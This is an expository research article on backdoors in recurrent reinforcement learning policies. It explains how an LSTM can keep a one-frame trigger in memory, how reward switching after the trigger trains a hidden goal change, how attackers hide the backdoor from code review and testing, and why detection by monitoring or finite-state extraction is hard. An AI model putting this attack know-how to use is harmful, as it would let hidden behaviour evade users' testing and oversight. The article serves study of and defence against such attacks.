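# Backdoors in Reinforcement Learning Policies with Memory: Behavior That Continues After the Trigger Is Gone

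## Why memory lets a brief trigger have a lasting effect

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment. At each time step the agent receives an observation, such as a video game frame or a car's sensor readings, and picks an action. The environment changes in response and returns a number, called the reward. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. In most current work the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts its parameters so that the agent collects more reward over time.

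Training usually runs in episodes, such as one game, one drive, or one attempt at a maze. *Leave no Trace* (2017) explains that after each episode, the next starts from a state drawn at random from a fixed distribution. For a robot, this can mean that a person puts everything back in place.

Someone who controls the training can give the policy a second, hidden behavior. This is a backdoor. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, write the idea as two conditions. Let x be an ordinary input and f(x) the same input with the attacker's trigger added. Then the backdoored policy π_bd should satisfy

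π_bd(· | x) ≈ π_clean(· | x) and π_bd(· | f(x)) ≈ π_target(· | f(x)).

A backdoored policy acts like a clean policy on ordinary inputs and switches to the attacker's target behavior on triggered ones. The target behavior might be a fixed action, a different goal, or failure at the task. The trigger can be as simple as a 3×3 patch of pixels in the corner of an image, or it can span several steps, such as a particular sequence of four moves by another player.

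Applied to each time step separately, these conditions cover only the steps when the trigger is in the input. Once the trigger is gone, the input is an ordinary x again and the policy should return to normal. In *TrojDRL*, Kiourti and colleagues (2019) built a backdoor of this kind by training Atari-playing agents to take a chosen action while a small patch was on the screen. To test how fast the attack could ruin a game of Breakout, they kept the patch in every state until the agent lost a life. This took 24 states on average in one version of the attack, compared with 723 for a normally trained agent.

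An attacker might prefer to show the patch once and leave. Whether that can work depends on whether the policy has any memory.

### What a memoryless policy cannot do

*Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2023) defines a memoryless policy as a function from the current observation to a probability distribution over actions. A policy with memory can instead use the whole history of observations and actions so far.

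Picture a delivery robot with a memoryless policy driving down a corridor. In one run an orange sticker appears in its camera image at step 12 and is gone at step 13. In another run there is no sticker. Suppose the camera image at step 13 is the same in both runs. The policy receives the same input, so it gives every action the same probability. The robot might still do different things in the two runs, because the policy can be random, but the odds are identical. The same holds at step 30, or at any later step t where the two observations match:

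P(action at t | observation at t, trigger seen earlier) = P(action at t | observation at t).

So the trigger can affect later behavior only by changing what the robot observes later. If the sticker made the robot turn left at step 12, then at step 13 it sees a different corridor, and everything after that may go differently. The trigger may also be a lasting change to the world, like a box left in the way. Otherwise, the effect ends as soon as the sticker is gone.

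*What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) contains a general theorem about policies whose memory is in the same state after two histories that end in the same observation. Suppose the right bet differs by a clear margin γ, so that some outcome has probability at least 1/2 + γ after one history and at most 1/2 − γ after the other. The policy must then make errors on at least one of them. The theorem concerns competent agents in general, but an attacker faces the same problem. The attacker wants the policy to take the target action after a trigger and the normal action otherwise. A policy that keeps only the last observation can't do both when that observation is the same in the two cases.

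Choosing actions at random does not let a memoryless policy respond to a trigger that is gone. *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* gives an example in which two different states both look "blue" to the agent but call for different actions. A memoryless policy can still reach its goal there by choosing at random until it happens to succeed. An attacker could likewise train a memoryless policy to take the target action some fraction of the time, but the policy would then misbehave just as often for users who had never encountered the trigger, and ordinary testing might well expose it.

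However, whether a policy is memoryless depends on what counts as an observation. Many game-playing agents receive several recent frames at once. The Deep Q-Network, which plays Atari games, takes the last four. *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (2021) points out that a policy which stores the last k observations is equivalent to a memoryless policy whose single observation contains all k. A trigger that appears in one frame therefore stays in a four-frame input for four decisions. After that, it leaves the input and the argument above applies.

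### Why agents have memory anyway

Designers give agents memory because in most tasks the agent can't observe everything. The standard model of such a task is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which has a true state that changes according to the agent's actions and an observation that reveals only part of it.

In *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*, Hausknecht and Stone (2015) use Pong to explain why a player needs information from earlier screens. A single screen shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving, and the player needs to know both. Four screens are enough to work out the direction. But they note that the Deep Q-Network will fail at any game that requires the player to remember something from more than four screens back.

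Their remedy was a recurrent policy. A recurrent network keeps a set of numbers, the hidden state, and updates it at every step from its previous value and the new observation:

h(t) = F(h(t−1), o(t)).

The policy then chooses its action from h(t) rather than from o(t) alone. Hausknecht and Stone replaced one layer of the Deep Q-Network with an LSTM (long short-term memory, a recurrent design with gates that control what it keeps and discards) and gave the network one screen at a time. The agent still played well on a version of Pong in which each screen had a 50% chance of being blank. Individual LSTM units had learned to respond to events that a single frame cannot show, such as the ball bouncing off a paddle or the agent missing the ball.

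A backdoor can use the same mechanism. If the robot in the corridor has a recurrent policy, its hidden state at step 13 can differ between the two runs even though the camera image is the same, because in one run the hidden state was updated at step 12 from an image with a sticker in it. The robot can then act differently on identical observations. But ordinary training doesn't reward an agent for remembering stickers, so the sticker's trace in the hidden state may fade within a few steps or have no effect on the choice of action. The attacker has to train the network both to keep the trace and to act on it.

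### The claim that one frame is enough

Yang, Iyer and colleagues (2019) observed in *Design of Intentional Backdoors in Sequential Models* that earlier backdoors switched off when the trigger left the input, so an attacker had to keep the trigger in view and run a greater risk of discovery. They claimed that a recurrent policy removes this limit. In their example, an attacker shows the trigger in a single frame of a self-driving car's sensor input, and the car's behavior changes "permanently from thereon."

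Yang and colleagues tested an LSTM agent in a small grid world. The agent sees only the 3×3 block of cells around it and has to reach a destination in the top right corner without falling into holes. They ran the same agent through the same grid twice. Without a trigger, it went to the top right. In the other run, a colored patch appeared in its window only at step 12, and the agent changed course and went to the top left, the destination the attacker had picked. They had trained it by rewarding it for pursuing the attacker's goal once the trigger had appeared.

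Their framing fits the POMDP because whether the trigger has appeared becomes another part of the true state that the agent can't currently see. A recurrent network trained on such a task learns to track it much as it would learn to track the direction of a ball. They add that a policy could remember the trigger for a while and change its behavior only when an important decision comes up. This is only a suggestion, and the agent in their demonstration switched without any such delay.

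"Permanently" is a strong word for the 2019 result, which is more safely read as showing that one step of trigger can redirect an agent for the rest of a fairly short episode. Later attackers were more cautious. In *BACKDOORL*, Wang, Javed and colleagues (2021) also wanted a brief trigger to avoid detection, and they chose an LSTM because the victim had to make a whole series of mistakes after the trigger ended. But they assumed that an LSTM's memory decays over time and lasts hundreds of steps at most, so they trained the victim to lose quickly. In *A Temporal-Pattern Backdoor Attack to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2022) kept the effect to ten steps or fewer, reasoning that longer memory needs a more complex network and more training.

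A trigger's effect normally cannot outlast the episode, because standard software resets the policy's memory when the episode ends. *Recurrent PPO*, a documentation page for the widely used training library Stable-Baselines3, has the user pass a signal at the start of each episode, which resets the LSTM. TorchRL, PyTorch's reinforcement learning library, sets the hidden state to zero at the same point. PyTorch's *Recurrent state lifecycle* warns that if the signal never fires, the hidden state carries over into the next episode without any error message, and it lists a "fresh" episode that inherits the previous one's behavior among the symptoms. With a backdoored policy, that bug could let one trigger spoil several episodes in a row. A system that runs continuously, with no natural episodes, might go a very long time without a reset.

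### Other things called persistence

Persistent triggered behavior here means target behavior that continues within an episode after the trigger has left the observation. The security literature also uses "persistence" in two other senses, and readers can easily mistake evidence for one sense for evidence of another.

In one kind of persistence, a backdoor stays in the network's parameters through further training. In *Inject Once Survive Later*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce robot movements. They then fine-tuned the models on clean data, as a customer would. On a real robot arm, their attack still succeeded 79.8% of the time on average, compared with 36.6% for an earlier method. The trigger was an object in the scene, such as a blue mug, and the success rate compares tasks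 with the object present and absent. It doesn't measure what the robot would do if the mug disappeared halfway through a task.

Some agents keep notes, files or a database between sessions. If an attacker gets a poisoned entry into that store, the agent may read it days later and act on it. Because the entry is stored outside the network, clearing the hidden state would not remove it. With persistent triggered behavior, clearing the hidden state removes the trace of the trigger, but the backdoor remains in the parameters and the next trigger can reactivate it.

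### Forcing an action or changing the goal

Backdoors also differ in what they make the agent do. *TrojanTO* (Dai, Ma and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes action-level from policy-level attacks. An action-level backdoor forces a specific action whenever the trigger is active, and *TrojanTO* puts *TrojDRL* in this group. A policy-level backdoor changes the agent's longer-term goal without dictating individual actions. The grid-world agent of Yang and colleagues has a policy-level backdoor, since after the trigger it still steers around holes but heads for a different corner.

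Action-level and policy-level attacks call for different measurements. Dai and colleagues count their action-level attack as successful if, at a single triggered step, every component of the agent's action is close enough to the target. The attack can score perfectly even if the agent returns to normal one step later. A policy-level attack is more naturally measured by where the agent ends up or how much reward it loses, which depends on many steps.

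Memory matters more to a backdoor that changes the agent's goal than to one that changes individual actions. An attacker with an action-level backdoor can still do long-term harm by showing the trigger repeatedly, or by forcing one bad action when the damage would be irreversible. Changing the goal with a single brief trigger is harder, because the agent has to keep pursuing the new goal even when its current observations alone would lead it to pursue the old one.

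### How the attacker gets in

All of this assumes an attacker with a lot of access, but of a fairly ordinary kind. The user wants a trained policy but lacks the skill or computing power to train one, so she pays someone else to do it or downloads a finished model. Yang and colleagues imagine a model-sharing marketplace, or a contractor who sells simulation and training in the cloud. Kiourti and colleagues also consider a weaker attacker, who tampers only with the training environment and so controls the observations and rewards but not the agent's actions. Dai and colleagues instead modify a model after training.

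The attacker must also be able to produce the trigger once the policy is in use. Some studies assume that the attacker can edit the agent's input. Wang and colleagues instead make the attacker the opponent in a two-player game, who activates the backdoor through its moves. In the cloud-computing example of the 2022 temporal-pattern attack, a malicious customer could produce the trigger by sending a suitable series of job requests.

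If the user tests the policy, it will do well because it behaves normally without the trigger. She can also read the code, and Wang and colleagues point out that a program with an explicit variable for "triggered or not" would reveal the backdoor to anyone who read it. Training an LSTM to imitate that program removes the variable. The LSTM instead keeps the record of the trigger in its hidden state, among numbers it uses for everything else.

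## How an LSTM stores the fact that a trigger appeared

Besides the hidden state h, an LSTM carries a second set of numbers from each step to the next, the cell state c. This is the longer-lived store, and the rest of the policy never reads it directly. To update both, the network computes three gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that work like valves, and a candidate g, which is the new content it might write. With x(t) for the observation at step t, the standard equations, which Yang and colleagues also used, are:

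i(t) = σ(W_i x(t) + U_i h(t−1) + b_i) (input gate)

f(t) = σ(W_f x(t) + U_f h(t−1) + b_f) (forget gate)

o(t) = σ(W_o x(t) + U_o h(t−1) + b_o) (output gate)

g(t) = tanh(W_g x(t) + U_g h(t−1) + b_g) (candidate)

c(t) = f(t) ⊙ c(t−1) + i(t) ⊙ g(t)

h(t) = o(t) ⊙ tanh(c(t))

Training sets the weights W and U and the biases b. The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, tanh maps it into the range from −1 to 1, and ⊙ multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry. The network stores information in c(t) by keeping a fraction of the old value and adding a fraction of the candidate.

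### One cell at three moments

Suppose the delivery robot in the corridor sees its orange sticker at step 12 and never again, and one cell of its LSTM has learned to record that a sticker has appeared. The numbers below are invented to illustrate what each gate has to do.

At step 12 the sticker drives the input gate to 0.95 and the candidate to 0.9. The cell held 0 before, so it now holds 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. On images without a sticker the input gate has to stay near 0, or each image of bare wall would change the stored value.

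From step 13 on, the input gate is shut, so each step multiplies the cell's value by the forget gate. If that gate stays at 0.99, the cell still holds 0.645 at step 40.

At step 40 the corridor forks. With the output gate fully open, the cell contributes tanh(0.645), or about 0.57, to the hidden state, compared with 0 in a run without a sticker. Later layers can convert that difference into a left turn instead of a right one. With the output gate shut, the cell contributes 0 in both runs and the robot behaves normally, although the cell still stores the record of the sticker. An output gate that opened only at forks would produce the delayed switch that Yang and colleagues suggested.

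### How fast the record fades

If the forget gate stays at a constant value f and nothing new comes in, a fraction f^k of the stored value remains after k steps. The value halves every ln(0.5)/ln(f) steps. The last column of the table gives the bias b_f that produces each gate value when the gate's other inputs are zero.

| Forget gate | Steps to halve | Left after 100 steps | Bias needed |
|---|---|---|---|
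| 0.5 | 1 | almost nothing | 0 |
| 0.73 | 2.2 | almost nothing | 1 |
| 0.9 | about 7 | 0.003% | 2.2 |
| 0.99 | about 69 | 37% | 4.6 |
| 0.999 | about 693 | 90% | 6.9 |

Networks normally start training near the top of this table. *Improving the Gating Mechanism of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) explains that standard initialization sets the forget gate's bias to 0, which puts the gate around 0.5, and that a common trick is to start the bias at 1. Even then, the memory of a trigger would be gone in a dozen steps. To keep it longer, training has to push the gate much closer to 1, which happens only if the task rewards long memory. *Multi-timescale Representation Learning in LSTM Language Models* (2020) estimated memory timescales from the average forget gates of an LSTM trained on English text. More than 90% of them were under 10 steps, though the longest reached about 150.

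An attacker who runs the training can initialize the forget gates so that the LSTM retains information longer from the start. *Slower is Better* (2021) describes chrono initialization, which sets each forget-gate bias to the logarithm of a random number between 1 and T_max − 1, where T_max is the longest memory the designer wants. If T_max is 600, some forget gates start near 0.998.

A forget gate fixed at exactly 1 would stop the decay, and the original LSTM worked that way. But according to *Understanding LSTM* (2019), the original LSTM's cell values tended to keep growing on a continuous stream of input, so researchers added the forget gate to let the network clear them.

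The fraction of a trigger's record that survives in an LSTM cell is the product of the forget gate's values at every step since the trigger. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) puts the memory of a well-trained LSTM at several hundred steps, in line with the assumption behind *BACKDOORL*. That is a reasonable rule of thumb when the gate stays close to 1. In a real network, the gate changes at every step, and a single value of 0.1 removes 90% of the remaining record, whatever the values at other steps.

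### How feedback can hold a value indefinitely

So far the stored value has only leaked. But the hidden state also feeds back into the gates and the candidate at the next step, so a network can keep rewriting a value that would otherwise fade. The simplest example is a single number that follows the rule

h(t) = tanh(2h(t−1)).

Starting from 0.1, the rule gives 0.20, 0.38, 0.64, 0.85, 0.94 and 0.95, then settles at about 0.96. Starting from −0.1, it settles at about −0.96. Zero also maps to itself, but a tiny deviation from it doubles at the next step. Near ±0.96 the slope of the curve is about 0.17, so an error shrinks to about a sixth of its size at each step. The number can therefore stay near 0.96 or −0.96 for as long as the program runs. Vecoven, Ernst and Drion (2020), in *A bio-inspired bistable recurrent cell allows for long-lasting memory*, call this "never-fading" memory. They show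 that it depends on the strength of the feedback, because with a factor of 1 or less in place of the 2, zero is the only resting point and every value decays toward it.

The number can store a trigger this way if −0.96 means "not seen", +0.96 means "seen", and the observation adds an input u inside the tanh. An input that lasts one step moves the number from −0.96 to the positive side only if u is more than about 1.9. After a weaker input, the number returns to −0.96 and no trace remains. Unlike a leaky cell, this memory therefore ignores small disturbances.

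A weaker push can also flip the number if it lasts long enough, because the lower resting point disappears once a constant push exceeds about 0.53. A push of 0.6 is far too small to flip the number in one step, but it carries the number across zero after 12 consecutive steps. A detector tuned to one strong signal can therefore also respond to a long run of weak ones.

An LSTM can form such loops through its weights, often across several units, but whether it does depends on training. Vecoven and colleagues tested whether networks could reproduce a random number after a stream of irrelevant ones. On sequences of length 5, the LSTM's mean squared error was 0.0016. At length 50 it was 0.99, about what a network would get by always answering zero. One version of their own cell, designed to have two stable states, still had an error of only 0.0005 at length 600. Remembering whether a trigger appeared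 is easier, since the network needs to store only a yes or no, not an exact number.

Lambrechts, De Geeter and colleagues (2021), in *Warming up recurrent neural networks to maximise reachable multistability greatly improves learning*, tracked how many stable states recurrent networks had during training. Most ordinary networks began with one, and on tasks that need long memory they started to learn only when that number rose. One test, which was close to the attacker's problem, used a T-shaped maze. The agent saw a cue at the first step, walked down a corridor of up to 200 cells, and had to turn the way the cue had indicated. Agents whose networks had more stable states earned more reward.

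That correlation doesn't show which comes first. But Lambrechts and colleagues also pretrained networks to have many stable states, and those networks generally learned the long mazes faster. The same pretraining made some networks worse at recognizing handwritten digits, a task that needs more precise short-term processing. Applying it to only half of each layer largely avoided this problem.

### What truncated training can teach

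For the network to learn any of this, training has to connect a value stored at step 12 with its effect at step 40. Backpropagation through time does this by treating the steps of an episode as layers of one deep network and carrying the error backward through them. Along the cell state, each step back multiplies the error signal by the forget gate's value, much as each step forward multiplies the stored value. A gate near 1 leaves the signal almost unchanged, but with a gate of 0.5, less than one hundred-millionth of the signal remains after 28 steps.

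Backpropagating through a long episode takes a lot of computation, so most training code cuts episodes into segments. In the usual arrangement, which Tallec and Ollivier (2017) describe in *Unbiasing Truncated Backpropagation Through Time*, the state passes forward from one segment to the next, but the error doesn't pass back. With segments of 20 steps, an error at step 40 is traced back only as far as step 21, so it can't train the input gate to store the trigger at step 12. Only errors at steps 12 to 20 can do that.

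Training an LSTM on short segments biases it toward short memory. *Real-Time Recurrent Learning using Trace Units in Reinforcement Learning*, by Elelimy, White and colleagues (2024), points out that standard reinforcement learning code uses segments that don't overlap, so only the error signal from the last step of each segment reaches back through the whole segment. A trigger on the last step of a segment gets no error signal from later steps.

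An LSTM trained on short segments can still learn to remember the trigger for much longer than one segment. Tallec and Ollivier note that the state passed to the next segment may contain information about the distant past, which the network can learn to use. Suppose the eight steps between the trigger and the end of a 20-step segment are enough to teach the network a self-sustaining state. The network applies the same update rule at every later step, so the state will last 800 steps as readily as eight. If the cell leaks instead, training pushes it much less strongly toward long storage. After eight steps, a forget gate of 0.99 has kept 92% of the value and a gate of 0.999 has kept 99%, a difference that hardly affects the action. After 300 steps, they have kept 5% and 74%, but no error signal within a 20-step segment reflects that difference.

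*Adaptively Truncating Backpropagation Through Time to Control Gradient Bias* (2019) says the usual remedy is to make the segments longer than the memory the task is expected to need. An attacker who controls training can do this, but it requires more computation and isn't guaranteed to work. In an artificial problem where every effect arrived within 23 steps, Tallec and Ollivier found that training diverged even with segments of 100 steps and converged only at 200. They had built the problem so that short-term and long-term effects opposed each other, which makes it a hard case.

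### Inside the grid-world agent

Yang and colleagues looked for the stored trigger in their own agents by comparing a clean agent with a backdoored one. Both had a first layer of 64 LSTM units and a second of 32, and both had trained on 17×17 grids with 30 holes, but only the backdoored agent had trained with the trigger. The researchers ran each agent 350 times through 27×27 grids with roughly 90 to 100 randomly placed holes, both without a trigger and with one at step 12, and plotted the average hidden and cell values over time.

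The units showed one of three patterns. Some showed an impulse, in which their values jumped when the trigger appeared and soon returned to the normal range. Some showed no clear response. Others showed a step, in which their values left the normal range and stayed outside it for a long time. Both agents had units of the first two kinds, but only the backdoored agent had units that showed a step.

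A stored trigger should produce a step response, but the plots alone don't prove that the units store the trigger. After the trigger, the backdoored agent walks toward a different corner and sees different parts of the grid, so a unit that only tracked the agent's heading would also shift and stay shifted. The comparison with the clean agent doesn't rule this out, because the clean agent kept going to the usual corner and its heading units would not have shifted.

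The more important evidence comes from an intervention in which Yang and colleagues manually changed the values of some step-response units while the agent was moving. The agent switched from the user's destination to the attacker's, or the other way round, and still avoided holes. This shows that the values of those units influence the agent's destination, and that the agent can change destination without losing its ability to navigate.

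Yang and colleagues conjecture that an LSTM stores this kind of long-term information in very few cells, but their experiment can't establish that. They don't report how many units they edited, in how many runs, or how often the destination changed. They also don't describe editing other units by the same amount for comparison. Copies of this information could exist elsewhere in the network. The researchers saw a similar effect in other backdoored agents, but all of those agents performed the same navigation task.

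A step response is not enough to identify a backdoor. Yang and colleagues expected that a clean agent might need one too, for example to make a long U-turn out of a dead end. This complicates their proposal to monitor the LSTM's internal values. *Learning to Navigate in Complex Environments* (2016) had already provided some evidence for the concern. It studied clean agents that had to find a goal in a maze and then return to it repeatedly. A plot of one LSTM agent's cell values showed a separate cluster for each of the four possible goal locations. An agent that has found its goal and needs to return to it can benefit from keeping a value changed for the rest of the episode.

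### Switching without a trigger, and switching back

The backdoored agent sometimes changed its destination without being shown the trigger. In an empty 23×23 grid, it walked to the attacker's corner in all 1,000 trials. Since the grid had no holes to rearrange, these were effectively 1,000 repetitions of one case. In an empty 19×19 grid, the agent went to the correct corner.

Yang and colleagues traced the failure to the units with step responses. Somewhere between steps 23 and 30, their values left the normal range, much as they would after a trigger. The opposite failure occurred in a run where the agent had seen the trigger. The value of one such unit suddenly dropped at step 20, and the agent failed to reach the attacker's destination. Most such failures occurred in grids quite unlike those used in training.

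They conjecture that the gates of these units behave abnormally in unfamiliar surroundings. The input gate may suddenly open fully and let in something other than the trigger, or the forget gate may suddenly drop and erase the record. The LSTM equations allow either, but no gate values were published for these runs, so the conjecture remains untested. One could test it by recording the gate values around step 24, then repeating the run with the input gate held shut to see whether the agent still switches.

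Feedback could also explain why a larger empty grid caused trouble when a smaller one didn't. In an empty grid, the agent's 3×3 window looks the same for many steps in a row. If that view pushes a self-sustaining state even slightly toward "trigger seen", the pushes could add up until the state flips, as in the example with a push of 0.6. This is also speculation, and both explanations could be true, since an input gate that is slightly open for a long time is one way to deliver a weak, steady push.

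Yang and colleagues suggest training on more varied grids or adding "peephole" connections, which let the gates read the cell state directly, but they don't report trying either. An attacker would have good reason to try them, because the backdoor could be discovered if the agent walks to the wrong corner during an ordinary test.

### What later work found in other recurrent policies

The most detailed later study, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), examined a recurrent network with no backdoor that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The network's memory has three LSTM layers of 32 channels each, and each channel is a map with one value for every square of the board. The study found that many channels stand for a direction, and a high value on a square means that a box, or the player, will later move in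 that direction from there.

To check that the network depended on these stored plans, they erased the previous values of selected channels at each step and let the network recompute them from the latest observation. Erasing the 59 channels that held plans lowered the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%. To compare equal numbers of channels, they also erased 37 randomly chosen plan channels, which lowered it by 41.3%. Editing the box and player channels made the agent take a different move in 88.1% of attempts. The main findings held up in four more networks trained separately. The grid-world experiment lacks comparable controls and success counts.

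The network can also store a plan before acting on it. When two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, one set of channels stores the second move well in advance, and a short-term set takes it over once the first box has passed. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of the same kind of network, found that the network's internal plan predicted actions about 50 steps ahead. So a recurrent policy can learn to store a plan and carry it out later, which makes a trigger with a delayed effect more plausible.

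The comparison with Sokoban is limited because a Sokoban player sees the whole board at every step, so the network can rebuild a lost plan from the current observation, while a backdoored network can't recover a trigger that has disappeared. The Sokoban plan also occupies well over half of the channels, whereas a backdoor may need to store only a single yes or no. This difference in size is a reason not to extend the "very few cells" conjecture to every kind of goal.

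*Hidden States as Value Gradients* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for similar caution. It argues that in continuous control tasks, such as making a robot walk, a recurrent policy's hidden state can track how expected future reward changes with the situation. If the policy switched goals, much of its hidden state would then need different values, even if a single unit had set off the switch.

Another line of work tries to replace the whole memory with something a person can read. *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2018) converts a recurrent policy into a machine with a limited number of memory states and explicit rules for moving between them. A backdoor should appear in this machine as a group of states that the agent enters only after the trigger. But *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2020) finds that shrinking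 these machines to their smallest form can merge situations that a person would consider clearly different, and warns against relying on the result to understand a policy. A more basic obstacle is that if a user builds the machine only from runs without the trigger, it may lack the states that would reveal the backdoor.

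## Training persistence by changing the reward after the trigger

Yang and colleagues trained their backdoored grid-world agent using an ordinary LSTM and learning algorithm. They inserted the backdoor by changing only the training environment.

### Two kinds of episode

Each training episode takes place in one of two environments. In the normal environment, the trigger never appears and rewards follow the user's goal throughout. In the trojan environment, the trigger appears at a random time step. Rewards follow the user's goal before that step and the attacker's goal after it, until the episode ends, even though the trigger has gone.

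The reward itself is sparse:

- +1 if the agent reaches the correct corner, which is the top right if no trigger has appeared and the top left if one has;
- −1 if it falls into a hole or goes to the wrong corner;
- 0 at every other step.

The agent gets no feedback on whether it should have reacted to the trigger until the episode ends, which may be dozens of steps after the trigger appears.

Let m stand for the hidden part of the POMDP's state, which is 0 until the trigger appears and 1 from then on. The reward at each step is then

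r = (1 − m) · r_usr + m · r_adv,

where r_usr is the user's reward and r_adv the attacker's. In a POMDP the best action depends on the whole history, as *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, but to choose a corner here the agent needs only one fact from it, the value of m.

It would be simpler to give the agent m as an input, or to build a network with a separate part for each task. Yang and colleagues rule out a multi-task architecture because it might make the user suspicious, and because the attacker may not be able to choose the architecture.

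### Why ordinary training rewards remembering

The learning algorithm was proximal policy optimization (PPO), which alternates between collecting experience and adjusting the policy. At each update it maximizes

E[ min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ) ].

The advantage A estimates how much better an action is than the policy's average from the same situation. The ratio ρ is the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. PPO makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative advantage less likely. The clip function limits ρ to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, so changing the policy too much in one update doesn't improve the objective.

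The trigger does not appear in this formula. But suppose the agent walks through the same cells in two episodes, one with a trigger at step 12 and one without, and ends up in the top right corner both times. The triggered episode ends with a reward of −1 and the other with +1. PPO tends to make the move at step 20 less likely in the triggered episode and more likely in the other. These adjustments work against each other if the hidden state is the same in both episodes. But if the hidden state still contains some trace of the trigger, the network can make both adjustments and earn more reward, so training strengthens the trace.

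The agent can earn more by remembering the trigger. Let q be the share of trojan episodes, and suppose the agent never falls into a hole and never arrives before the trigger appears. If it ignores the trigger and always goes to the top right, it earns (1 − q) − q = 1 − 2q per episode on average. If it always goes to the top left, it earns 2q − 1. If it remembers the trigger, it earns 1.

When q is 0.5, an agent that ignores the trigger earns 0 on average, whichever corner it goes to. When q is near 1, an agent can earn close to the maximum by always going left, so learning to detect the trigger would add little reward. The attacker therefore needs the normal episodes to create the backdoor as well as to keep the agent useful.

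### Keeping the two goals in balance

Yang and colleagues adjust q as training goes on. After each update, the program measures the agent's performance in the trojan environment, P_t, and in the normal one, P_c. At the start of each episode it draws a random number between 0 and 1, and it chooses the trojan environment if that number is greater than

0.5 + (P_t − P_c).

This gives the agent more practice in the environment where it is doing worse. If its success rate is 0.6 in the trojan environment and 0.8 in the normal one, the cutoff is 0.3 and the program chooses the trojan environment 70% of the time. If the two rates are equal, it chooses each environment half the time. Once the gap reaches 0.5, it chooses only the environment where the agent is weaker. An agent that always went to the top right would succeed in normal episodes and fail in trojan ones, so it would train only on trojan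 episodes until its behavior changed.

Yang and colleagues expected catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old skill while learning a new one. The rule also helps with this problem, because if either skill gets worse, the agent sees more of the episodes that train it. Yang and colleagues don't compare the rule with a fixed mixture of episodes, though, so its contribution is unknown.

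A sparse reward makes large grids hard to learn, because an untrained agent seldom reaches either corner. Yang and colleagues therefore started agents on simple grids and gradually moved them to harder ones. They plotted learning curves for a 5×5 grid with no holes, a 5×5 grid with one hole and a 7×7 grid with three, with ten runs of each. Learning took much longer on the more complex grids. Small grids may also make the backdoor itself easier to learn, since the error signal has to pass through only the few steps between the trigger and the final reward.

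They trained agents with several network configurations and put the backdoor into most of them. The backdoored agents took longer to train than clean ones but ended up about as good at the user's task.

### How well the grid-world agent performed

Yang and colleagues ran the main tests on the same clean and backdoored agents whose internal values they examined, both trained on 17×17 grids with 30 holes. The success rate is the share of 1,000 trials in which the agent reached the correct corner.

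On the training configuration without a trigger, the two agents' success rates were 94.8% and 93.4%. Yang and colleagues attribute both figures to "the backdoor agent," evidently by mistake, so it is unclear which one belongs to the clean agent. This matters little, because with 1,000 trials each, a gap of 1.4 percentage points could easily be chance. They give no success rate for triggered trials on this configuration, but they do for many others:

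| Grid | Holes | Clean agent, no trigger | Backdoored agent, no trigger | Backdoored agent, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7 | 7 | 92.8% | 94.6% | 54.9% |
| 11×11 | 22 | 85.6% | 93.9% | 70.1% |
| 15×15 | 15 | 98.6% | 95.9% | 97.6% |
| 19×19 | 38 | 95.2% | 93.7% | 92.3% |
| 23×23 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 23×23 | 46 | 96.4% | 91.4% | 96.5% |
| 27×27 | 27 | 99.8% | 79.5% | 99.6% |

On small, crowded grids, the agent often failed to reach the attacker's corner after seeing the trigger. On the 7×7 grid with seven holes, it got there only 54.9% of the time. The same agent reached the user's corner in 94.6% of trials without a trigger, so the holes alone can't explain the failures. Yang and colleagues suggest that the LSTM's cell values may not have time to settle after the trigger on such a small grid. A late trigger would also leave the agent few moves to turn around, but they don't report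 the step at which it appeared in these trials.

A perfect score in triggered trials means little without the matching score from trials where no trigger appeared. On the 27×27 grid, the agent walked to the attacker's corner in 99.6% of trials with the trigger and succeeded in 79.5% of trials without it. Since the agent failed in only 0.4% of triggered trials, falling into holes probably accounts for few of the failures without the trigger. In most of those, the agent presumably walked to the attacker's corner anyway. The trigger still made a large difference, because the agent went to that corner in at most 20.5% of trials without it. On the empty 23×23 grid, the agent went to the attacker's corner with or without the trigger, so the trigger made no difference.

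These figures describe one backdoored agent. The learning curves suggest that the method works repeatedly on small grids, but they don't show how much success on large grids would vary between trained agents.

### Missed triggers and false activations

Yang and colleagues think an attacker has to trade missed triggers against unintentional activations. An agent that switches goals readily will catch nearly every trigger but will sometimes switch without one. Requiring stronger evidence before the agent switches raises precision, the share of switches that a trigger caused, but lowers recall, the share of triggers that cause a switch. Yang and colleagues expect real attackers to prefer precision.

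That preference makes sense if triggers are rare. Suppose the attacker shows the trigger in one episode out of 1,000, the agent responds to it 99% of the time, and it switches by mistake in 1% of ordinary episodes. The agent will then make about ten mistaken switches for every intended one, and the user will probably discover the problem before the attacker gets much use from the backdoor. An attacker who can show the trigger again loses little if the agent misses it once.

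They suggest increasing precision by giving the agent a large negative reward whenever it switches without a trigger. The agent already loses 1 point for going to the wrong corner, so this would penalize false activations more than missed triggers. They didn't test the larger penalty or train a series of agents with different settings to measure the trade-off.

### An OFF-trigger

The same approach could in principle produce an agent that switches back. Yang and colleagues propose an ON-trigger that activates the attacker's policy and an OFF-trigger that returns the agent to normal. Some training episodes would need a third stretch, after the OFF-trigger, in which rewards follow the user's goal again. The variable m could then go from 1 back to 0, and the network's memory would have to record which trigger appeared last.

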